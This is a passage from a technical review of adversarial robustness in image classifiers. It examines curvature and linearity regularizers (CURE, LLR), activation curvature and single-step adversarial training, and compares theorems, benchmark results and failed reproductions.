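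In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for a series of short perturbations that reach the decision boundary, with each perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They then measured the distance to the boundary in random directions within the space these perturbations span, and the curvature at points on the boundary, using a method they say corrects errors in earlier estimates.

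Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. The flattening was weaker in randomly chosen subspaces than in adversarial ones. The distance to the boundary also grew slowly and smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added dimensions, so adversarial examples fill large connected regions in these subspaces. This helps gradient attacks with random starts, which have trouble with small isolated pockets. But the adversarial subspaces were chosen using an attack, so the measurements describe the surroundings of adversarial examples that attacks can already find.

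## CURE: a regularizer that penalizes curvature

Adversarial training makes a network robust and flattens its loss surface, but the flatness may not cause the robustness. They could both result from something else that training on adversarial examples does. To try to flatten the loss surface directly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks with a curvature penalty called CURE (curvature regularization), which never trains on the loss of a perturbed image. The networks became robust, and the researchers concluded that lower curvature is a "driving effect" of adversarial training rather than a by-product. They supported this conclusion with a theorem about quadratic losses and measurements of how well CURE networks withstand attack.

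### The shortest fooling perturbation

Suppose that there are two classes and that the second-order approximation of the loss is exact. The network classifies x correctly while the loss is below t = ln 2, or about 0.69. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the margin, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, and u its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that raises the loss to t. Theorem 1 of the paper states that for positive ν

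(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The lower bound follows from the most that a perturbation of length α can raise the loss. The slope adds at most ‖g‖α, when the perturbation points along the gradient, and the curvature adds at most ½να², when it points along u. A successful perturbation must raise the loss by at least c, so ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c, and solving this quadratic for α gives the bound. The upper bound follows from a perturbation along u or −u, with the sign chosen so that the slope does not lower the loss. This perturbation raises the loss by exactly |gᵀu|α + ½να². It succeeds at the length where this increase reaches c, so the shortest successful perturbation can't be longer than that.

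With a gradient of length 1 and a margin of 1, the lower bound falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 1/3 at ν = 12. A margin of 1 simplifies the arithmetic, though it is slightly more than the cross-entropy allows with two classes. For large ν, the bound shrinks roughly as √(2c/ν), so doubling the bound requires cutting the curvature to a quarter.

A smaller gradient also raises the bound, but by less when the curvature is higher. Halving the gradient doubles the bound from 1 to 2 on a flat surface, but raises it only from 0.5 to 0.59 at ν = 4.

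The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to u, because the same direction then maximizes both slope and curvature. In the example with ν = 4, the lower bound is 0.5. The cosine measured before adversarial fine-tuning (0.43) gives an upper bound of 0.61, and the cosine measured afterward (0.90) gives 0.52. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the fine-tuned network, if the quadratic model holds.

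The theorem's bound is looser for the most common attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value to ε. The theorem bounds Euclidean length, and a perturbation that changes all 3,072 pixel values by ε has a Euclidean length of about 55ε. A more serious limitation for the causal question is that the theorem holds the gradient and the margin fixed.

### From the Hessian to a penalty

CURE aims to make every eigenvalue of H small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached a usable penalty in five steps:

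1. Begin with the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the squared Frobenius norm of H (the sum of its squared entries). Squaring penalizes upward and downward bending alike.
2. Rewrite the sum as the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries. This avoids computing the full matrix.
3. Replace Hz with the finite difference (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h.
4. Replace the random vectors with a single direction, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖. Only a few eigenvalues are large, so most random directions would be wasted, whereas the gradient tends to point where the surface bends sharply. Using g itself gave almost identical results. They preferred the sign because they were testing ℓ∞ attacks.
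5. Minimize ℓ(x) + w‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² over the network's weights, where the constant w sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h².

The point x + hz lies in the FGSM direction from x, so CURE samples the same part of the loss surface as single-step adversarial training. However, it penalizes any difference between the gradients at x + hz and x, rather than the loss at x + hz. Single-step training fails when the network bends the surface enough to make that one point harmless, but under CURE this bending raises the penalty.

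Fine-tuning started from an ordinary trained network and lasted 20 epochs. The step h rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed there. The value of w was 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a WideResNet-28-10. A step of 1.5 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about 0.027. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where such a change would be negligible. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is about 7/255, just inside the radius of 8/255 used in the tests. The 0-to-1 scale fits better with the paper's stated aim of measuring curvature at the scale of an attack.

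The penalty applies to curvature in only one direction, but the Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian, estimated from 100 random directions per image, also fell during fine-tuning. The final curvature profile closely resembled that of an adversarially fine-tuned network.

The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong training attack. The time saved is smaller than this suggests, because the update has to differentiate the penalty, which already consists of gradients. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) timed one epoch on the same type of graphics card at about 100 seconds for ordinary training, and about 500 each for CURE and for adversarial training with a three-step attack. CURE's speed advantage therefore depends on a short fine-tuning run and on a comparison with slower attacks.

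### How robust CURE networks are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD-20 at ε = 8/255. They took the results for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues' earlier work:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
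| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The paper calls these results comparable to adversarial training, which is generous for the smaller network, where CURE is more than seven points behind. Still, CURE raised accuracy from zero to most of what adversarial training reaches. On SVHN, at the larger radius of 12/255, it raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the shortfall comes either from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen values of h and w.

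They also checked for gradient masking. Against the WideResNet, PGD with 40 steps and PGD with 100 steps both left 41.1% accuracy, barely below the 41.4% for 20 steps. The gradient-free SPSA attack was weaker and left 44.5%. SPSA and PGD-100 reached similar losses on all but a few of 1,000 images. These results are some evidence against gradient masking, but none of the attacks targeted each wrong class in turn. Attacks that do so have since lowered the accuracy estimates for both CURE and adversarial training.

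Qin and colleagues ran such an attack on published networks and on networks they had retrained themselves with softplus units:

| Network | Clean | 20-step attack | Attack on every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 80.76% | 39.76% | 37.57% |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25% | 48.89% | 44.54% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |

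Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released the network with the 37.57% result, because Qin and colleagues mark the networks they retrained with a letter for the activation function and this one has no letter. The listing places it among WideResNet-28-8 models, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published no result for that size, and its clean accuracy matches neither of their CIFAR-10 networks. It is probably a version of their WideResNet, since AutoAttack left the published WideResNet with 38.50% accuracy and the ResNet-18 with only 33.70%.

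Retraining raised CURE's accuracy under the strongest attack by almost eight points, and Qin and colleagues credit most of the improvement in their retrained baselines to the learning-rate schedule. This supports the explanation that poor settings caused part of CURE's original shortfall. A larger retrained CURE network, WideResNet-40-8, reached 45.51%. With both methods retrained on WideResNet-28-8, CURE was 3.4 points behind adversarial training under the strongest attack, compared with 8.2 under the 20-step attack.

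The gap narrowed because the 20-step attack, which takes little compute, had estimated robustness more accurately for CURE networks than for adversarially trained ones. When the strongest attack replaced it, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for the retrained CURE network and 8.0 points for the adversarially trained one. The published networks show the same pattern, with drops of 2.2 and 4.4 points. CURE networks were still somewhat less robust than adversarially trained ones.

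AutoAttack's published results are consistent with this. The two CURE networks scored 2.9 and 2.6 points below the accuracies first reported, about the same as the 3.0-point drop for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Eight of the 49 networks in that evaluation dropped by more than 30 points.

For both CURE networks, targeted APGD alone left the same accuracy as the full ensemble, to a hundredth of a percent. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so no other attack succeeded on an image where targeted APGD failed. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 47.69% accuracy on the WideResNet when run alone. If CURE had hidden adversarial examples from gradients, Square Attack should have found at least a few that APGD missed. SOAR, a later penalty derived from the full second-order approximation, did well against PGD but badly against AutoAttack, so a curvature penalty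 doesn't guarantee reliable gradient-based attacks.

### Slope or curvature

CURE networks are robust, but this may be because their loss is less steep rather than because it has lower curvature. The penalty is the squared length of the difference between two gradients. If training halves every gradient, the penalty falls to a quarter, even though the surface bends as much as before relative to its slope.

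Separating the two requires lowering the curvature without changing the slope. Srinivas and colleagues came close to doing this through the design of the network. They proved that a network's normalized curvature (its largest curvature divided by the length of the gradient) is at most a weighted sum of its layers' curvatures, where the weights depend on the layers' widths and slopes. Convolutions and other linear layers have no curvature, so limiting the curvature of the activation functions and the slopes of the linear layers can lower this bound without computing a Hessian.

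In place of ReLU they used a centered softplus,

s(x) = (1/β) · ln((1 + e^(βx))/2)

which approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β goes to zero. Training adjusts β in each activation layer and penalizes large values. They also rescaled the convolutional and fully connected layers so that none of them can lengthen a difference between two inputs, and put a penalized cap on the scaling in the batch-normalization layers. An epoch took about 160 seconds.

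They compared ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All the networks had clean accuracies between 76% and 78%. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD at two ℓ2 radii:

| Training | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
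| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature design cut normalized curvature to about a quarter, slightly increased the gradient length, and gained only about two points of robust accuracy. CURE gained almost 24 points at radius 0.1, even though its network had more curvature than the low-curvature one. CURE's network had the same gradient length as the network trained with a plain gradient penalty, and their robust accuracies were within a point of each other. These results make it hard to credit most of CURE's robustness to reduced curvature.

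Theorem 1 would have predicted a larger benefit from the low-curvature design. Its lower bound on the shortest fooling perturbation rises by about 70% when the design replaces the ordinary network, if we use the largest possible margin, c = 0.69, and the average gradients and Hessians that Srinivas and colleagues measured. This is a rough check, because averages over test images can be far from the values at a typical image, but it suggests that a quadratic model fitted at an image exaggerates the effect of curvature further from that image.

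Reducing curvature did help once the slope was low. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at radius 0.1 and 4.6 at radius 0.2, even though the gradients got slightly longer. One would expect the benefit to grow with the radius because the curvature term is quadratic. At ε = 8/255, an ℓ∞ perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, almost nine times the larger radius here, so curvature may well have contributed more in CURE's original tests than in this comparison.

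The evidence supports a weaker claim than the original one. A network can become robust without training on adversarial examples, and tests with stronger attacks have confirmed this for CURE. But CURE lowers both slope and curvature, and lowering curvature while barely changing the slope did little for robustness. Low curvature seems to extend the distance over which a gentle slope protects the network, so it contributes to robustness but is probably not the main cause at small radii.

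### Changing the activation function

Training with an explicit curvature penalty still takes about four times as much computation as standard training, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026). The paper studies a related problem, how to keep maps of the pixels that influenced a decision stable under small changes to the image. One option it considers that needs less computation is to replace ReLU with a smoother activation function, which lowers input curvature without adding a penalty to the loss.

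Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, combined this option with adversarial training. For a two-layer network with output aᵀσ(Wx), where σ is the activation function, the Hessian of the output is

Wᵀ diag(σ″(Wx) ⊙ a) W

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With the weights fixed, a smaller second derivative σ″ makes the Hessian smaller. Singla and colleagues combined this with Theorem 1 to argue that activations with low curvature should favour robustness, though they offer the argument as intuition and not as a proof. In ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD-10, more sharply curved activations did produce larger top eigenvalues of the input Hessian.

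The effect on robustness differed from what the argument suggests. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network with the most curved activation, LiSHT, had a robust accuracy of 92.3% on training images and 47.2% on test images. The network with the least curved, SiLU, had 56.2% and 48.9%. The gap shrank from 45 points to 7, almost entirely because training accuracy fell. ReLU ended at 49.3% on test images, slightly ahead of SiLU, and its lead was larger at the best checkpoint, 51.1% to 49.4%.

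On CIFAR-100, SiLU scored 24.3% at the end of training against 18.8% for ReLU, but the two were level at their best checkpoints. Low-curvature activations therefore limited robust overfitting without raising peak performance. LeakyReLU also limited it, even though it has a kink, where the change in slope can be small, so smoothness isn't essential.

Another of their experiments is direct evidence against the idea that less curvature is always better. They varied β in the function x · sigmoid(βx), whose largest second derivative is β/2. As β increased from 0.5 to 10, final robust accuracy on test images rose from 45.2% to 50.6%.

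Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a wider range of values and used AutoAttack. Across two architectures, three adversarial training methods and both CIFAR datasets, robust accuracy peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same activation function that Singla and colleagues varied, reached 54.79% when this value was 7. It reached 51.37% with ReLU and 48.08% with the standard version of the function, whose second derivative is at most 0.5. Singla and colleagues' best setting, β = 10, corresponds to a largest second derivative of 5, which is consistent with the 4 to 10 range.

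Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the same curve appeared in every comparison. They argue that below the best range, the network is too close to linear to represent the task well, and clean accuracy falls there in ordinary training too. The largest second derivative can't be the whole explanation, because ELU and GELU have similar values (1.0 and 0.8) but reached 43.11% and 51.69%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above the range to a sharper loss surface, but they measured sharpness with respect to the network's weights, in networks without adversarial training. It is still unknown whether curvature with respect to the input follows the same pattern in their robust networks.

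## LLR: a regularizer that penalizes departure from linearity

CURE penalizes bending in only one direction, so a network could satisfy it and still bend sharply elsewhere in the allowed region. Qin and colleagues proposed the local linearity regularizer (LLR), which searches the whole region for the point where the first-order prediction is most wrong. It penalizes an estimate of γ, the linearization error, so if it works as intended, it should produce networks that are both robust and easy to evaluate.

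### The bound and the objective

The penalty comes from a bound mentioned earlier, Proposition 4.1 of the paper. For every allowed perturbation δ,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |gᵀδ| + γ

The proof splits the change in loss into the linear term gᵀδ and the remainder ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ. The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the remainder's absolute value is at most γ by definition. Qin and colleagues' paper was accepted at NeurIPS, where a reviewer called the result trivial, which is fair as a comment on the proof.

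LLR adds both terms of the bound to the training loss. Let δ* be the perturbation with the largest linearization error. Training minimizes the average over images of

wℓ(x) + λ|ℓ(x + δ*) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ*| + μ|gᵀδ*|

where w, λ and μ are constants. For each batch, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the cube.
2. Take a fixed number of projected gradient steps that increase the linearization error, and call the end point δ*.
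3. Compute the objective at δ* and update the weights to lower it.

On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used w = 2, λ = 4 and μ = 3, and raised the radius from 0 to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. The search took 10 or 15 steps, depending on the network.

Another reviewer asked why one should minimize an upper bound on the rise in loss instead of the rise itself, as adversarial training does. With a perfect search, there might be no reason to. The two methods differ most when the search is weak, and the objective with the CIFAR-10 constants shows how, taking the case where gᵀδ* is positive. If the true loss at δ* lies above the plane, the objective simplifies to 4ℓ(x + δ*) − 2ℓ(x) − gᵀδ*, so training mostly lowers the loss on the perturbed image, much like adversarial training. If the true loss lies below the plane, the objective is 6ℓ(x) + 7gᵀδ* − 4ℓ(x + δ*), and training raises the loss at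 δ*. Adversarial training never does this, so when a weak attack ends in a dip in the loss surface, it deepens the dip that LLR would fill in.

A third reviewer objected to the slope term. The bound has to hold for every δ, so the natural penalty would be on the size of the whole gradient, but LLR penalizes the slope only along δ*. In toy (a) above, with the loss 0.1δ₁ + 2δ₂², the linearization error depends only on δ₂, so the search leaves δ₁ at its random starting value. The penalty counts the slope in the first coordinate in proportion to that value, so on average it counts half of the full slope. The random start therefore partly offsets the problem, but the objection holds for any single update.

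LLR also needs a smooth network. Its objective contains the input gradient, so updating the weights requires the second derivative of the activation functions, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink. Qin and colleagues therefore used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), for both LLR and the retrained baselines. The choice of activation affects the comparison, because switching from ReLU to softplus on a Wide-ResNet-40-8 raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 46.89% to 49.79% under their strongest attack.

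### When γ alone is enough

A steep plane has a γ of zero and no robustness, so penalizing γ alone shouldn't work for an arbitrary loss. Qin and colleagues show that for the cross-entropy and the squared error it can, as long as a particular quadratic approximation is accurate:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀGδ + r(δ)

G is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, the Hessian that the loss would have if the class scores were linear in the input. For the cross-entropy it is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, which is also the exact Hessian for a ReLU network. The last term, r(δ), is the approximation error. Moving the first two terms to the left gives ½δᵀGδ ≤ γ + |r(δ)|, so the curvature in G must be small when γ and |r(δ)| are both small.

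The remaining step goes from curvature to slope. When the input moves by δ, each class score changes by some amount. To first order, the loss rises by the average of these changes, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the change in the correct class's score. The curvature term δᵀGδ is the variance of the same changes under the same weights. The correct class alone contributes p(gᵀδ)² to that variance, where p is its probability, so the variance can't be smaller than this. It follows that

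|gᵀδ| ≤ √(2(γ + |r(δ)|)/p)

For the squared error, a similar argument gives |gᵀδ| ≤ 2√(ℓ(x)(γ + |r(δ)|)). (The published version has an extra factor of √2 that the proof doesn't need.)

As an example that ignores r, suppose an image's correct class has probability 0.8, so the loss starts at 0.22. If γ is 0.02, the slope term is at most 0.22 and the loss stays below 0.47 throughout the region. This is under the threshold of 0.69, so the image is safe. If γ is 0.1, the slope term could reach 0.5 and the bound on the loss rises to 0.82, which is too high to guarantee safety. Because the limit on the slope term scales with the square root of γ, halving that limit requires cutting γ to a quarter.

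The loss could still be a steep plane in principle. The cross-entropy curves upward as a function of the scores, and a network whose scores curve in just the opposite way could cancel that curvature. This would make r large, but the result assumes that r is negligible and does not bound it.

Qin and colleagues tested the prediction by removing the slope term. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet-28-8 trained with γ alone reached 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 51.13% with both terms. Removing the slope term had a much larger effect on ImageNet, where robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.3%. Adversarial training reached 39.7% there, so LLR loses most of its advantage when the objective penalizes only nonlinearity. This fits the evidence from CURE that much of the robustness comes from a gentle slope.

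### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The strongest attack in the CIFAR-10 tests, which Qin and colleagues call multi-targeted, aims at each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts per class. The untargeted attack has the same number of steps and restarts but always pursues the current best rival. For the larger network, Wide-ResNet-40-8, at ε = 8/255, the results with softplus were:

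| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Adversarial training performs best under the two weaker attacks and LLR under the strongest.

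The comparison with TRADES is the least secure. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that well-trained TRADES networks usually have a clean accuracy of 84 to 85%, not 88%, and suspected that the retrained version favoured clean accuracy over robustness. The reviewer remained sceptical after the rebuttal but voted to accept the paper. The published TRADES network, a Wide-ResNet-34-10 with a clean accuracy of 84.91%, was 52.58% accurate under the same multi-targeted attack. LLR's 52.81% is therefore better described as a tie with the best method of 2019, and Qin and colleagues claim only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

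They do claim a new record on ImageNet, where they trained a ResNet-152. The other baseline in this table is adversarial training with extra layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. Robust accuracy is under the untargeted attack:

| Radius | Training | Search steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial, denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
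| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial, denoising layers | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR was more robust than adversarial training and more accurate on clean images. It trained in 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. The tests covered only 1,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, so LLR's 7.3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The tests left out the multi-targeted attack because looping over 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 graphics cards. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered robust accuracy more for adversarial training than for LLR, so omitting it probably doesn't exaggerate LLR's lead.

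The fivefold speedup depends on the choice of baseline. Qin and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gains almost nothing from more than four attack steps. They argue that ImageNet often needs many more, but their ImageNet experiments compare LLR only with the 30-step version. LLR's main results on CIFAR-10 used 10 or 15 search steps, so there is little reason to expect a similar speedup on that dataset.

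LLR's advantage disappears at 16/255. No method keeps more than 7.5% robust accuracy, and LLR's clean accuracy is 13 to 16 points lower than that of the other two. Qin and colleagues suspect that the radius is too large, since the attacks visibly change the content of the images. In one picture of a bobsled, the perturbation erased the curb beside the track. LLR's requirement that the loss stay nearly linear over so wide a region may also leave the network too little freedom to classify well, because a surface with the same curvature departs from its tangent plane 16 times as much at 16/255 as at 4/255.

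### Weak attacks, strong attacks and two-step training

On an exactly linear loss, a stronger attack would do no better than a single gradient step, so Qin and colleagues compared how much accuracy each network lost as they strengthened the attack. The accuracy of the Wide-ResNet-28-8 trained with LLR fell 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%, while that of the adversarially trained network fell 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. Using only the weaker attack would therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

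Showing that linearity made the difference is harder. In the table for the larger network, TRADES, which has no explicit penalty on curvature or nonlinearity, lost only 2.5 points between the 20-step and the multi-targeted attack, while LLR lost 3.6 and CURE 3.9. So a network trained without such a penalty can also have a small gap between weak and strong attacks, and adversarial training, which lost 8.2 points, looks like the exception.

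Training with a deliberately weak search gives clearer evidence. Qin and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks with one or two search steps, using either the adversarial objective or LLR with only the γ term:

| Training | Search steps | Clean | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.0% |
| LLR, γ only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.6% |
| LLR, γ only | 2 | 90.46% | 44.5% |

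Adversarial training failed here as it had on the wider networks, but two-step LLR kept 44.5%, about five points less than the γ-only network with a full search. Its measured values of γ on test images were also similar to those after adversarial training with 20 steps. Two-step LLR and two-step adversarial training had the same search budget, so the difference must come from how they used the point they found. Given the case of the dip above, a plausible explanation is that LLR penalizes the bending that would make a weak search fail.

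The one-step row is a reason not to read too much into smoothness. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss around one test image, a deer, and the surface was smooth after both one-step and two-step LLR. Yet the one-step network failed on more than 98% of images under attack. A single image can't show how smooth the network is in general, but a steep, nearly linear loss would produce both a smooth surface and almost no robustness.

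### Later tests of the published network

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the published Wide-ResNet-40-8 the following year and measured an accuracy of 52.84%, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. It was the only one of 49 deterministic defenses whose reported accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. This is partly because the original evaluation was careful, which would have reduced the gap for any network. It used 20 restarts for each of nine target classes, or 180 runs of 200 steps, which is far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

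Targeted APGD alone left 52.85% accuracy, and the other three attacks together broke only one more image out of 10,000. Square Attack alone left 60.01%. As with CURE, these results give no sign that the network's gradients keep gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples.

APGD on the cross-entropy, however, left 55.70%, nearly three points too high. Greater linearity wouldn't necessarily close that gap, because with more than two classes the point of highest loss need not be misclassified. Suppose that at one allowed point the correct class has probability 0.40 and nine others share the rest equally. The loss is 0.92, but the classification is correct. At another point the correct class has probability 0.45 and a single rival has 0.50, so the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the classification is wrong. An attack that found the exact maximum of the cross-entropy would return the first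 point and report a failure. The 2γ guarantee concerns only the value of the loss, so an evaluator who wants to count errors also has to maximize a function that tracks misclassification.

By current standards, 52.84% is low. It ranks 69th on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and CURE's 38.50% ranks 87th. The top-ranked model, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, reaches 73.71% after adversarial training with an additional 300 million synthetic images. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but RobustBench ranks it second because a gradient attack adapted to its added operator reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none newer than 2024. Progress since 2019 has come largely from bigger networks and more training data, not from explicit penalties on nonlinearity.

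### Failed reproductions

AutoAttack's result confirms the robustness of one set of published weights. It is less certain that other people can get the same robustness by following the recipe. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) wrote in *SOAR* that they could not reproduce CURE's results with either the released code or their own. For LLR, they cited a failed attempt by Yang and colleagues but did not describe one of their own.

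That group's figures appear in Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, which compares several training methods using its own implementation of LLR. On CIFAR-10, with a Wide-ResNet-40-10 and a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), LLR had 22.05% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.58% under a multi-targeted attack, compared with 43.51% and 42.11% for adversarial training. On SVHN, LLR had 20.95% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, compared with 49.47% for adversarial training.

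In these results, LLR also lost more accuracy to the stronger attack, 7.5 points against 1.4, which is the reverse of Qin and colleagues' finding. The network's clean accuracy of 91.44% suggests that the penalty was too weak, or that training failed to reduce it. But Qin and colleagues' two-step network had almost the same clean accuracy, 90.46%, and three times the robust accuracy, so a different balance between accuracy and robustness can't fully explain the difference. Yang and colleagues also estimated how fast the outputs could change within the region, and got a value 3.6 times as high for LLR as for adversarial training, so their version of LLR had evidently not made the network insensitive to its input.

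Their result shows that adding the penalty to the loss is not enough by itself and that the details of training matter a great deal. It doesn't show that LLR can't work, because they trained each network once, with a different optimizer setup from Qin and colleagues'. Qin and colleagues' retrained networks count as a successful reproduction of CURE, though not a fully independent one, since Alhussein Fawzi co-wrote both papers.

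### Linearity or flatness

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, accept that the shape of the loss matters but argue that LLR targets the wrong property. What protects a network, in their view, is a small gradient everywhere in the region, whether or not the loss is linear. Let K be the largest value of ‖∇ℓ‖₁ at any allowed point. Their theorem states that

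ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + εK

for every allowed δ. The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ and adds up the slope along the way. No pixel value moves by more than ε, so the total rise can't exceed εK. Their regularizer searches for the point with the largest gradient and penalizes the gradient there.

They are right that linearity isn't the goal for robustness, since a small γ still allows a steep plane, which their bound excludes. But the two properties are less opposed than they suggest, because flatness in this sense implies approximate linearity. The true and predicted changes in loss are each at most εK in size, so γ is at most 2εK, which is small when K is small. LLR with both of its terms also aims for flatness, by limiting the slope at the image and the departure from that slope elsewhere.

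Flatness isn't necessary for robustness either. The loss 0.01 · sin(100δ) from the earlier examples has a maximum slope of 1, so with ε = 1 the theorem's bound on the rise is 1, but the loss never rises by more than 0.01.

Xu and colleagues' experiments are too narrow to decide between the two regularizers. They tested only on MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, where their method kept 96.82% accuracy under PGD-40 and LLR kept 95.63%. They gave LLR the constants Qin and colleagues chose for colour photographs. They based their claim that flatness, not linearity, is "critical to adversarial defense" on plots around two images. All four of their attacks use gradients, but Croce and Hein found that on MNIST the gradient-free Square Attack was stronger than either targeted APGD or FAB. The 1.2-point lead under PGD could easily change under a gradient-free attack.

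## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because every batch needs ten extra gradient computations. FGSM needs only one, so researchers keep returning to single-step training, even though it often produces a network that withstands FGSM and almost no other attack. Qin and colleagues' one- and two-step training left γ on the order of 10, so the failure clearly involves the shape of the loss surface. It is less clear how training produces that shape, and why it does so within a few dozen batches.

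### Two ways to lower the training loss

Single-step adversarial training can lower its loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes the second outcome as a degenerate minimum of the training loss. It can occur because the network's weights determine both the perturbation and the loss on the perturbed image.

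They looked for it in an Inception v3 network from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The network had been trained on ImageNet against a variant of FGSM that takes one step toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. When this attack changed pixels by up to 16 levels out of 256, the network classified 73.9% of the images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. When the attack took many small steps instead, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% correctly and the ordinary one 0.7%.

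Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 test images. The one-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was longer on average after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had not simply become flat. Plots of the loss showed sharp bends very close to the image, where the gradient was a poor predictor of where the loss rose further out.

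They then attacked both networks in several ways. The entries are error rates, and both networks had 22.0% error on clean images:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step examples made for Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

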